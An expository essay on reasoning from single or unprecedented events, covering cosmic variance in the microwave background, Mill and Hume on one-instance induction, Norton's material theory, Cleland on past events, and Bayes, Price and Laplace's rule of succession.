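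In *The Logic of Cosmology Revisited*, the philosopher Chris Smeenk disputes the thesis about laws, answering both Ellis and the earlier philosopher Milton Munitz, who held that cosmologists should not expect to discover laws of the universe. Their argument assumes that evidence for a law consists of instances, as each black raven is an instance of "all ravens are black". Smeenk calls the demand for many instances "a red herring". The motion of Mars, for example, is not an instance of Newton's laws. Astronomers combine the laws with assumptions about the masses and forces in the solar system, derive an equation for the path of Mars, and compare it with observations. The first equation, which includes only the Sun's pull, fits roughly, and adding the pull of other planets improves the fit. Astronomers accepted Newton's theory largely because such refinements kept working.

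Smeenk, in *Cosmology*, adds that astronomers kept the same law of gravity in their models of the solar system for over two centuries while they refined everything else. Smeenk argues that a theory of the universe could earn support in the same way, by describing this one universe in more and more accurate detail. This reply to Ellis is sound but limited, because Newton's law was never confined to one object. Astronomers could apply it to moons and comets, and physicists could test it on falling bodies and on lead weights in a laboratory. But the universe also has many parts, which helps Smeenk's case. Nearly all the laws in a cosmology textbook, such as Einstein's equations for gravity, are about these parts, and cosmologists extend the laws to the whole.

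The steady-state theory began from a worry much like Ellis's. As Smeenk recounts in *Philosophical Aspects of Cosmology*, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold argued in 1948 that local laws might depend on the large-scale state of the universe, so nobody could safely extend them to the distant past. They therefore assumed that the universe looks much the same at all times and places. The theory made sharp predictions, including how many distant radio sources astronomers should find, and a survey in the 1960s found more. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported the cosmic microwave background, a faint glow from every direction that the Big Bang theory explains easily and the steady-state theory does not. These observations led cosmologists to give up the steady-state theory, even though they had only one universe to observe.

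Smeenk admits two limits to this kind of success. First, some proposed laws apply only to the whole, such as a law that space is finite, and no test on a part can establish them. Second, we can see only a limited region because light travels at a finite speed. John Manchak proved in 2009 that even an observer who knew the full geometry of that region could not, in general, work out the shape of the whole. His proof joins copies of what every observer can see, with other material between them. The result is usually a different universe that each observer would find indistinguishable from the original. Cosmologists get round this by assuming that our region is typical, which may well be true but is itself a claim about the whole.

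The other limit is that extending local physics works only because large-scale conditions have little effect on local physics. Smeenk treats this as a fact about our universe that could have been false. If gravity near the Sun had depended on how much matter lay billions of light-years away, cosmologists might never have got started.

Philo's warning against carrying local principles into new conditions still has force in one area, the application of Einstein's theory of gravity to galaxies and to the universe as a whole. On this theory, according to the figures Smeenk gives, ordinary matter makes up only about 4% of all matter and energy. The rest is dark matter and dark energy, which we detect only by their gravitational effects. Some critics suspect that the theory fails at these scales. Smeenk reports that most cosmologists accept both substances, partly because several kinds of evidence,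 with different sources of error, agree on the amounts. No theory of gravity yet covers the very earliest moments, when quantum effects would have mattered, so cosmologists studying them are close to the position Philo described.

### What one sky can show

Cosmologists can say exactly how much they lose by having only one universe to observe, at least for one important measurement. The cosmic microwave background is light that has been travelling since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Its temperature is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and varies across the sky by a few parts in 100,000. These variations come from slight differences in density in the early universe, which later grew into galaxies.

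Cosmologists break a map of these variations into simpler patterns, much as an engineer breaks a musical sound into pure notes. They number the patterns by multipole, written l, with higher numbers for finer patterns. At l = 1, half the sky is slightly warmer than the other half, mostly because of our own motion. At l = 2, the warm and cool patches are about 90 degrees across, and a typical pattern has two of each in a ring around the sky. At multipole l, the patches are about 180/l degrees across.

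Each l has 2l + 1 independent patterns, so there are five at l = 2. A map of the sky gives one number for the strength of each pattern. The standard theory treats each number as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and it predicts only the width of the curve for each l. Cosmologists estimate the width from the average of the squares of the 2l + 1 numbers, and they call this average the strength of the variation at that multipole.

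An average of five random draws is not very reliable. For a bell curve centred on zero, the square of a single draw typically differs from its long-run average by √2 times that average. Averaging over 2l + 1 independent draws divides this by √(2l + 1). The fractional uncertainty in the strength at multipole l is therefore

√(2/(2l + 1))

which at l = 2 is √(2/5), or about 63%. Cosmologists call this uncertainty cosmic variance.

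| Multipole l | Size of patches | Independent patterns | Uncertainty in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% |

A better telescope would not reduce these figures, because they assume a perfect measurement of the whole sky. Observing a second sky would reduce them, but we would have to do it from somewhere very far away. Ellis remarks that someone who travelled at almost the speed of light for 10,000 years would still be inside our galaxy, and that waiting 20,000 years would make no noticeable difference in a universe more than ten billion years old. Ellis compares us to someone who must work out what the whole Earth is like from the top of one mountain.

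Cosmic variance matters most in the argument over a weak signal at the largest scales. NASA's WMAP satellite found less variation there than the standard theory predicts, and so did the European Space Agency's Planck satellite, which published its final results in 2018. The strength Planck measured at l = 2 was a little over a fifth of the predicted value. Some cosmologists attribute this to chance. Others, Ellis reports, think it needs an explanation, and one candidate is that the universe is small. A small universe would have no room for the longest waves, so it would have weaker variation at large scales.

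The shortfall is less impressive than it sounds. With only five draws, the standard theory gives a strength this low or lower about 5% of the time. If a small universe would produce such a weak signal half the time, the likelihood ratio would favour it by roughly ten to one. That is real evidence, but someone who began by giving a small universe a 1% chance should still give it less than 10%. Some other measures make the weakness look much rarer, but cosmologists devised them after noticing that the signal was weak.

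Ellis's thesis about probability raises the question of what "5% of the time" means when there is only one sky. The phrase refers to an imaginary collection of skies that all obey the theory, just as the probabilities for the new die referred to throws that nobody would ever make. The figure is as reliable as the theory behind it, and this theory has been tested in many other ways on the same sky. It makes a similar prediction for each of more than two thousand other multipoles, and Planck's measurements agree closely with most of them.

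If the universe were small enough, light from the same place could also reach us by two different routes, and the map would contain pairs of circles with matching patterns of warm and cool spots. Cosmologists have searched the WMAP and Planck maps for such circles and found none, which rules out many of the small universes that could have explained the weak signal. A universe slightly too large to produce matching circles might still weaken the longest waves a little. Even a perfect temperature map would give us only the same five numbers at l = 2 that we already have.

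## How a single case can be enough

Cosmologists would learn a good deal from a second sky, but chemists seldom need a second sample. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill drew attention to this difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, people who trust the chemist's accuracy assume that every other sample will share them. If they want someone to repeat the experiment, it is only because the chemist may have done it badly. People treat crows differently. Everyone Mill knew of had seen only black ones, yet he thought that a single reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region would deserve belief. (As it happens, hooded crows, which are common in Scotland, have grey bodies.)

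Mill asked why one instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction", while in other cases thousands of instances barely support a general claim. He wrote that anyone who could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

The strength of an induction depends on more than the number of cases. For thousands of years Europeans saw only white swans, and they were wrong to conclude that all swans are white. They had also seen only people whose heads were above their shoulders, and they were right to conclude that all people are like this. Yet the evidence for this second conclusion was slightly less unanimous, because the Roman writer Pliny had reported otherwise. Mill's explanation was that a bird's colour is more likely to vary than the position of a person's head. This explanation relies on knowledge of how animals vary in general, which counting swans cannot provide.

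Mill held that whatever is true in one case is true in every case of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". Swinburne's reply to Hume faced the same difficulty.

### Hume on one experiment

Hume faced a version of Mill's question a century earlier. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he explained our beliefs about causes by habit, which grows stronger with each repetition, so that the first instance "has little or no force". But in the part of the book titled *Of knowledge and probability*, he also said that we can learn a cause from one experiment, "provided it be made with judgment" and we have first removed every irrelevant circumstance. This looks like a contradiction, because nobody forms a habit from a single instance.

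Hume's solution was that even if we have seen a particular effect only once, we have had "many millions" of experiences that support a wider principle, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. That principle is habitual, and the new experiment falls under it. Hume thought adults reason this way so routinely that they no longer notice their beliefs growing stronger with each instance. Mattey infers in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that if we still have doubts after one good experiment, it is because we have met contrary cases, not because we have seen too few.

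The principle that nature repeats itself when the circumstances are alike explains how one experiment can teach us anything. It doesn't explain why chemists trust one sample more than birdwatchers trust a thousand crows, since it applies equally to both and doesn't specify which circumstances matter. Hume offered some rules for finding out which do. For instance, if different things have the same effect, we should look for a quality they share, and if similar things have different effects, we should look for a difference between them. Because these rules require comparing several cases, somebody who has only one must already know from other experience which features are likely to matter.

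### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, answers Mill by comparing two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so we infer that all samples do. We could use the same form of inference, "some As are B, so all As are B", to conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The inference about bismuth is so secure that chemistry textbooks print melting points based on a few measurements. The inference about wax is poor because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Beeswax, for example, melts at about 63°C.

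Norton concludes that the form of an induction never makes it good. The inference about bismuth is good because samples of the same element are generally alike in their physical properties, and no such fact holds for wax. There are exceptions because some elements come in more than one form. The forms of sulphur, Norton's example, melt at slightly different temperatures, while white phosphorus melts at 44°C and red phosphorus at nearly 600°C. The conclusion about bismuth is therefore very probable, not certain, and Norton takes this to mean that such inferences have turned out true for most of the elements that chemists have tested.

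Someone who wants to keep a single rule for all inductions could add a condition, such as requiring the As to form a uniform group. Norton replies that, without mentioning particular facts about bismuth or wax, we can only say that "uniform" groups are those for which the rule works. He gives a similar reply to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the rule without added conditions supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Limiting the rule to properties that mark natural kinds would allow green and exclude grue, but scientists identify natural kinds by consulting their best theories, which consist of claims about particular subjects.

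Norton sums up his view in the slogan "All induction is local". Mill had come close to this view in a footnote, where he says that inductions about the planets would still be good even if the weather were a matter of chance.

The view also explains which analogies work. Schaumann could guess from meperidine's structure that it would dull pain because drugs with similar structures often act on the body in similar ways. Reid had no comparable fact to connect having moons with having inhabitants. Norton's chapter *The Material Theory of Induction* (2025), which summarises two decades of work, applies the same idea to drawing a curve through measurements. Physicists start with a straight line for the pressure and density of a gas because they already expect the two to rise together, and with a wave for the tides because they know tides come in cycles. Neither choice follows from a general rule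 that nature is simple.

Observing more cases is not always the best way to strengthen a weak induction. A person who has melted one candle can learn more by finding out what the other candles are made of than by melting ten more from the same box.

### What supports the warranting facts

One objection is that a warranting fact is itself a generalisation. Chemists know that samples of an element are alike only because they have examined samples, so this knowledge also comes from induction and should need its own warranting fact.

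The philosopher Thomas Kelly pressed this objection in 2010, and Skeels develops it in *A Tale of Two Nortons*. Skeels points out that Norton's 2003 paper contains two theories. In one, the facts themselves justify the induction, whether or not the scientist knows them. The regress then stops, because a fact, unlike a belief, needs no justification. But Kelly thinks this makes the problem too easy. A defender of the simple rule "some As are B, so all As are B" could equally say that the rule is justified because we happen to live in a world where it works. In the other theory, the scientist has to know the warranting fact. Since people know only finitely many things, the chain of support must then either end in something unsupported or be circular.

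In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2022), a draft of a book published in 2024, Norton accepts the circle and admits that his first answer to the problem of induction was "too hasty". His fuller answer is that claims in a mature science support one another, so support does not run only from observations up to more general claims. Archaeologists date an object from historical records and its style, physicists date it from its remaining carbon-14, and each group has used the other's results to check its own. Norton compares this structure to an arch, in which each side holds up the other.

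Mutual support can be worthless, as when two liars back up each other's story. The dating methods support each other better because each relies on its own measurements, so the two could have disagreed, and at first they did. Early radiocarbon dates for some ancient Egyptian objects were several centuries too recent, and scientists used tree rings to correct the scale.

Norton also explains how an arch gets started. Scientists may adopt a hypothesis before they have evidence for it, but they must then find independent support for it, an obligation he calls an inductive debt. If they cannot, they must give up the hypothesis and every result that depends on it.

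Skeels concludes that neither version of the theory solves Hume's problem. That seems right, because someone who doubts every induction will doubt the whole arch. But a person reasoning about an unprecedented event can grant that nature is uniform and still ask whether there is independent evidence for the particular warranting fact they rely on. For bismuth there is plenty of such evidence, since chemists have repeatedly checked the melting points of dozens of other elements.

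### What people infer from one case

Ordinary people seem to follow the same pattern. In 1983 the psychologist Richard Nisbett and three colleagues asked 46 students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never studied statistics, to imagine exploring a little-known island in the Pacific. The students read about three things they came across there:

- a bird called the shreeble, which was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree
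- a man from a people called the Barratos, who was obese and had brown skin
- a rare element called floridium, which burned with a green flame and conducted electricity

Some students read about one example of each, others about three and others about twenty. In the larger samples, every example had the same property. The students then guessed percentages for the whole group, such as how many of the island's shreebles were blue or how many Barratos men were obese.

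For both properties of floridium, and for skin colour, the most common estimate was 100%, even among students who had read about only one example. Taken together, the students' estimates for the birds and obesity after twenty examples were lower than their estimates for floridium and skin colour after one (p < 0.01). They explained their estimates by saying that samples of an element are all alike, while people differ in weight.

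This small study of students at one university tested how people generalise, not whether their generalisations are justified. The students got their confidence about floridium from school chemistry. People who had learned something false about elements would presumably have generalised from one sample just as readily.

### One event, many traces

Unlike the single samples discussed so far, an event in the distant past cannot be examined again, and some scientists regard the study of such events as second-rate. *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (Cleland, 2013) quotes Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, who wrote that hypotheses about the remote past can never be tested by experiment "and so they are unscientific".

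Cleland, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, replies that a single event usually leaves many traces. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, lava and buried trees over a wide area, and a geologist needs only a small part of this to know that it happened. To predict the eruption, the geologist would have needed to know nearly all the conditions underground. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Cleland calls this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination. She concludes that scientists who study past events have an advantage over experimenters in this respect.

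According to Cleland, these scientists usually first propose several rival explanations for some puzzling traces, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Her main example is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, about 66 million years ago, which killed the dinosaurs other than birds. Before 1980 the proposed causes included climate change, volcanoes, disease, a nearby exploding star and a meteorite, and many palaeontologists doubted that anyone would ever know.

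In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues reported unusually high levels of the metal iridium in the thin layer of sediment that marks the end of the Cretaceous. Other researchers found the same excess around the world, and at some sites in North America the level was a thousand times higher than normal. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the centre with the iron when the planet formed. Many meteorites contain much more, but volcanoes also bring up material from deep inside the Earth, and huge eruptions were covering part of India with lava at about the time of the extinction. The iridium therefore ruled out most of the earlier explanations for the extinction and left two, an impact and volcanoes.

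The next find distinguished the impact explanation from the volcanic one. In 1984 researchers described quartz grains from the same layer that were full of criss-crossing sets of parallel fractures. Quartz breaks this way only under enormous pressure, and geologists knew of such fractures only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. They looked for the same pattern in the products of large eruptions and did not find it. In the early 1990s geologists identified a buried crater of the right age, about 180 kilometres wide, at Chicxulub in Mexico.

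Bayes' rule shows why several traces of one event can be as informative as several events. Suppose, for illustration, that the iridium was three times as probable if an asteroid hit as if only volcanoes were involved, and the quartz a hundred times as probable. If the two finds are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis one does not change the probability of the other, we can multiply the ratios to get 300. Initial odds of ten to one against an impact then become thirty to one in favour, a probability of about 97%.

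This works because the lines of evidence are independent. A second sample of iridium from the same cliff would add very little, because whatever produced the first sample would probably have produced the second. An article on the history website Brewminate analyses the same case and argues that strong support for claims about the deep past requires several independent lines of evidence and must meet strict conditions. The evidence that an asteroid hit the Earth easily meets these conditions. The claim that the impact caused the extinction is less secure, because the eruptions in India may have contributed and because the claim also depends on how the dust and darkness affected plants and animals.

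Each step in the argument relied on many earlier cases, so a follower of Hume could accept all of it, even though none of those cases was an asteroid ending a geological period. Geologists had already studied quartz from bomb sites and known craters, and iridium in rocks and meteorites.

Cleland's asymmetry has limits. Traces can disappear, and very few rocks survive from the time when life began. The asymmetry also does not help with a disaster that has not happened yet.

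### Knowing a cause from one instance alone

Some philosophers think a person can know the cause of an event without relying on any regularity. In the 1920s the American philosopher C. J. Ducasse defined a cause as the only change that took place next to an event just before it happened. By this definition, if striking a match was the only such change before it lit, the striking caused the flame, whatever happens to other matches. In a 1971 lecture the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that we often simply see one thing cause another, as when somebody knocks over a cup. She also pointed out that someone with a disease may know who passed it on, even though most people who meet a carrier stay healthy.

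Hume denied that a single instance shows us this much. When one ball hits another, he said, we see only that the first touches the second and moves before it. He therefore defined a cause partly in terms of other cases. One object causes another if it comes before and touches it, and if every object like the first comes before and touches an object like the second. He also gave a second definition, in terms of the mind's habit of passing from the idea of one object to the idea of the other. Scholars still argue about how the two definitions fit together, and Millican (2024) recounts how the tension between them led some in the 1980s to deny that Hume thought causation was only regularity.

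In *Hume and the 'Secret Connexion'*, Le Poidevin (2021) finds a tension between Hume's account of what causation is and his account of how we get the idea of it. Le Poidevin argues that we can explain our experience of causes, and the close link between causation and time, only if individual events are really connected.

Hume's definition has a further problem with unique events. If nothing else resembles the effect or the things that came just before it, the definition makes every one of those things a cause, because there are no other cases in which the pattern could fail. A Humean can avoid this only by describing the event more broadly, so that it resembles others.

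Humeans have a good reply to the claim that we can see causes in a single instance. Hume remarked that a traveller who stops at a river does so without pausing to recall what water does to people, because past experience affects our judgements without our noticing it. By the time we see someone knock a cup over, we have seen thousands of knocked things fall. Without such experience, it is much harder to tell what caused what. Suppose a child presses an unfamiliar button and the lights go out all over the house. The button may have done it, or there may have been a power cut at the same moment. Ducasse's definition would settle the question if the child knew that nothing else had changed, but the child cannot check every wire, and someone who did would need to know which changes can put lights out.

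This reply concerns how we know about causes. Anscombe and Le Poidevin could still be right that causation does not consist in regularity, and if so, the first event of its kind can have a cause in the same sense as any other. But nobody watched the universe or life begin, so scientists cannot observe the cause directly. They have to compare possible causes, which requires general knowledge.

### When the warranting fact is in dispute

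A single case can be enough when a well-supported warranting fact connects it to the question, but people can be mistaken about whether they have such a fact. Norton gives the example of Aristotle, who assumed that matter gets its properties from the elements in it. Since matter can be hot or cold and moist or dry, Aristotle concluded that there were four elements: earth, air, fire and water. The assumption went largely unquestioned for two thousand years, although nobody had found independent evidence for it. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier complained that suppositions like this had gained weight merely by being handed down.

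Even a warranting fact with excellent support can fail in a new setting. By the 1830s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. In 1859 Le Verrier made the same inference about Mercury, which was also slightly off course. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which they called Vulcan, and never found it. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 without an extra planet. The two arguments had the same form, so nobody could have discovered from their form that Newton's law warranted the first inference but not the second. The second failed because the law is less accurate so close to the Sun.

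Sometimes the background facts support no prediction. Norton imagined a ball resting exactly on top of a dome with a particular smooth shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever or to slide off at any moment in any direction, and they give no probabilities. The philosopher Richard Dawid objected that if the ball slid off after the same delay in trial after trial, we would expect it to do so again, although no fact would warrant that expectation. William Peden's *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* discusses this objection using an example of 20,000 trials, each with a delay of 16.8 seconds.

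Norton replied in two parts. If observers come to doubt that Newton's equations are complete, whatever theory they adopt instead will supply the warranting fact. If they remain certain of the equations, they have no more reason to expect the pattern to continue than a gambler certain that a roulette wheel is fair has to expect another black. Peden thinks that Norton's theory survives the objection but rejects the first part of the reply, because the equations never implied that a regular pattern was unlikely.

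After 20,000 identical results, most people would no longer be certain of the equations, and they would be right to suspect some hidden mechanism. After a single trial with a delay of 16.8 seconds, they could infer almost nothing about the next delay. Enough repetition can therefore make up for the lack of a warranting fact, but this doesn't help with an event that has happened only once.

Norton expects that scientists' disputes about the facts that warrant an induction will not last, because a small advantage gives one side more facts to argue from, which increases its lead. But the dispute in his own example, over whether dowsers can find underground water, lasted four centuries, even though anyone could test a dowser.

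Such a test is harder to arrange for the start of life. In 1953 the chemist Stanley Miller passed electric sparks through a mixture of water vapour, methane, ammonia and hydrogen, and obtained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. One careful run was nearly enough to show that this mixture yields amino acids, because chemists have excellent evidence that the same gases react in the same way under the same conditions. To conclude that amino acids formed this way on the early Earth, they also need to know that its air resembled Miller's mixture. Many geochemists now think that air was mostly carbon dioxide and nitrogen, which produce far fewer amino acids in similar apparatus. Nobody has a sample of it, so they have to infer its composition from a few very old rocks and minerals.

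## Probabilities from one past case, or none

Bayesians take a probability to be a degree of belief, and people can have a degree of belief about anything, including an event that has happened once or never. Geochemists who disagree about the early Earth's atmosphere can still say how confident they are that it resembled Miller's gas mixture, and Bayesians need only that confidence to begin.

The English minister Thomas Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, defined probability by what a bet is worth. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the early air was rich in methane. Someone who thinks it is worth £20 gives that hypothesis a probability of 20%. After Bayes died in 1761, his friend Richard Price found the essay among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society in 1763. Price explained in a covering letter that people used "probability" in different senses,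 partly depending on whether they meant past or future facts, but that everyone would agree a ticket is worth more when the event is more likely. The definition therefore works as well for the start of life as for tomorrow's weather.

### What repetition does to disagreement

The definition lets people attach a number to a unique event but does not help them choose the number. Suppose one geochemist thinks there is a 1% chance that the early air was rich in methane, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. An analysis of an ancient mineral then gives a result that is three times as probable if the air was rich in methane as if it was not. The first geochemist's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their estimates now differ by 40 percentage points instead of 19.

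More results of the same strength would eventually bring them together:

| Independent results | Began at 1% | Began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 3% | 43% |
| 3 | 21% | 87% |
| 5 | 71% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.99% |

Each result multiplies both geochemists' odds by three, so the hopeful one's odds stay about 25 times the doubtful one's. They agree in the end only because odds of 600 to 1 and 15,000 to 1 both amount to near certainty. Independent traces of a single event, such as the Cretaceous asteroid impact, work just as well as results from repeated events. People go on disagreeing when an event is unique and has left few traces.

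Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, credits the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with the most general account of how repetition leads people to agree. De Finetti called a series of events exchangeable for a person who thinks the order of successes and failures does not affect a sequence's probability. A theorem he proved in 1931 implies that, after a long enough record, anyone who judges a series exchangeable will expect successes about as often in the future as in the past, whatever probabilities they started with, unless they gave zero probability to frequencies near the true one. Multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

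Zabell regards this as a solution to Hume's problem of induction. Hume would surely have asked why we should judge past and future cases exchangeable. For an unprecedented event, though, the more pressing difficulty is the lack of a long record.

### Price's unknown die

All of the numerical examples in Bayes's essay are in an appendix that Price added. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, estimates that Price wrote about half of the published paper.

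Price imagines a die with an unknown number of sides. Before the first throw, nobody has any reason to expect one particular side rather than any of infinitely many others. The first throw shows that the die has the side that came up, but gives no reason to think it has many sides of that sort, or only one. Price therefore starts the calculation with the second throw. If the same side comes up again, the odds are three to one that the die has more sides of that sort than of all other sorts together.

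Bayes held that if we know nothing about an event, we should consider every value of its chance, from 0 to 1, equally probable. After p successes and no failures, the probability that the chance is below x is then x^(p+1). After one success, the probability that the chance is below one half is (1/2)², or a quarter, so the odds are three to one that it is above one half. After two successes the odds are seven to one, and after three they are fifteen to one.

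Price applied the same reasoning to a person newly arrived in the world who sees the Sun for the first time, watches it set, and has no idea whether it will come back. After it returns once, the odds are three to one that another return is more likely than not.

Price warned that these figures assume "a previous total ignorance of nature". People who have found nature generally regular can reasonably form a much stronger expectation from one or a few experiments, as chemists do from a single sample of bismuth. Everyone who studies the start of life also knows more about nature than the new arrival does.

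Stigler thinks Price's treatment of the first observation was unusually careful for the time. Price did not count the observation that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it, so ten sunrises count as nine. The English logician William Stanley Jevons was less cautious a century later. He wrote that if someone sees a shark for the first time and notices a pilot fish with it, the odds are two to one that the next shark will also have one. Stigler found that the first edition of Jevons's book had given odds of one to one, as Price would have, and that Jevons changed them without explanation. John Venn, another logician, asked which features had to recur, such as whether the fish had to swim in front and at the same distance, and whether the ocean, the season and the species of shark mattered.

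Price's rule seems right when the observer picks out the event only after seeing it. If someone had predicted the pilot fish beforehand, there would be no reason to leave the first shark out of the count. People asked how easily life starts only after they knew it had started here, and on a planet without life there would be nobody to ask. By Price's rule, life on Earth therefore shows only that life can start.

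### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who apparently worked independently of Bayes, did count the first observation. His popular account, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, explains the method with an urn that holds two balls, each black or white. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. The probability of this result is 1/4 if one ball is black and 1 if both are white. Laplace treats the two hypotheses as equally probable beforehand, so their probabilities are now 1/5 and 4/5. The probability that the next draw will be white is therefore (1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 1), or 9/10.

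When we know nothing about the chance of an event, Laplace replaces the two hypotheses with every possible value of the chance between 0 and 1, all equally probable beforehand. Averaging over them in the same way gives the rule of succession. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives the frequency we would get by adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. With no trials the probability is 1/2, and after one trial in which the event happened it is 2/3.

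Laplace applied the rule to the Sun. He counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the Sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Many writers have ridiculed this figure. Zabell points out that they tend to leave out the next sentence, in which Laplace says that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

The rule relies on strong assumptions, including that the event has the same chance in every trial and that the trials are independent. Norton notes that Laplace assumed this about sunrises. But if the Sun failed to rise one morning because the Earth had stopped turning, it would almost certainly fail to rise the next morning too. De Finetti's condition, that the order of outcomes makes no difference, would fail for the same reason.

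The assumption that every value of the chance is equally probable causes more trouble for unprecedented events, because it gives any event a probability of 1/2 before the first trial. Jevons accepted something like this. He thought that someone who did not know what "platythliptic" meant should give a probability of 1/2 to the statement that a platythliptic coefficient is positive. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic then had an even chance of being true for people who knew no Arabic.

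Laplace also worked out a version of the rule for more than two outcomes. If there are t possible outcomes, and the one that interests us has occurred s times in n trials, its probability in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + t). Suppose we are throwing a strange die and want to know the probability of a four. We could list two outcomes, "four" and "not four", or six, or a hundred:

| Outcomes listed | Before any throw | After one throw, a four | After 1,000 throws, 600 of them fours |
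|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 29% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 55% |

The number of outcomes we list hardly matters after 1,000 throws, but after one throw it affects the estimated probability more than the result does. A figure of 2/3 for an event that has happened once therefore mostly reflects a decision to list two outcomes.

### An event that has never happened

Laplace's rule also gives a probability for an event that could have happened in any of n past trials and never did. The probability that the next trial will pass without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If so, the probability that the trial after that will too is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The probability that the event will happen at least once in the next m trials is therefore

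m/(n + m + 1)

If a certain kind of accident has not happened in 80 years, the probability that it will happen next year is 1/82, or about 1.2%. We could equally well count months. The record is then 960 months long, and the probability of an accident in the next twelve is 12/973, which is also about 1.2%. With a shorter record, the two ways of counting disagree:

| Years without the event | Chance next year, counting years | Counting months | Counting days |
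|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With no record, the chance for next year is 1/2 if we count years and 12/13 if we count months. Someone who considers every monthly chance equally probable is therefore expressing a strong belief that the event will happen within the year, not ignorance about it. The choice of unit matters little once the real record is much longer than the imaginary trials. One imaginary accident in two months implies a much higher rate than one in two years, but 80 real years without an accident outweigh both.

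Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* offers a formula that avoids this inconsistency. But it also warns that Laplace's rule does particularly badly when we have watched for only a short time and have reason to expect a long wait. Changing the unit of time cannot fix that, because the formula leaves out that reason. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of disaster on the next flight after NASA's first twenty-four Shuttle flights, all safe, about four times the engineers' estimate. The next flight was Challenger's last, and in total two of the 135 Shuttle missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

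In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to put such knowledge back in when estimating when people will build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He called Laplace's 50% for the first trial "implausibly high" and replaced it with a figure based on common sense and comparable cases. He also had to decide when the record starts, what counts as a trial and how much weight to give the starting figure.

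The choice of starting estimate can matter for a long time. Suppose we give an accident a 1% chance in the first year and adapt Laplace's rule to match, so that after n years without an accident, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 100). After 80 such years the chance is about 0.6%, still more than half the starting estimate. Under Laplace's original rule, it would have fallen from 50% to 1.2% over the same period.

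Laplace's rule also implies that anything will happen if we wait long enough, because m/(n + m + 1) approaches 1 as m grows. On Laplace's figures, the Sun has a 44% chance of failing to rise at least once in the next 4,000 years. In 1767 Price used calculations of this kind against Hume, who had argued that uniform experience is strong evidence against any report of a miracle. Price argued that even after a million tides in a row, there is a real possibility that the tide will one day fail.

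Zabell traces the trouble to the prior. If we consider every value of the chance equally probable, we give no probability to the value of exactly zero, so we start out certain that the event is possible. In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving some probability to the extreme values. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses a rule of this kind that the British biologist put forward in 1932. In effect, the rule gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the event cannot happen and spreads the other half evenly over the values of the chance. After n trials without the event, the probability that it will happen in the next one is 1/(n + 2)², the square of Laplace's figure.

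For 80 years without an accident, this gives about 1 in 6,700, compared with Laplace's 1 in 82. The choice of trial matters again, since counting in months lowers the chance for next year to about 1 in 78,000. If the accident is possible, 80 years without one is more surprising when every monthly chance is assumed equally probable than when every yearly chance is. So a long record removes the effect of this choice only for people who were already certain that the event could happen.

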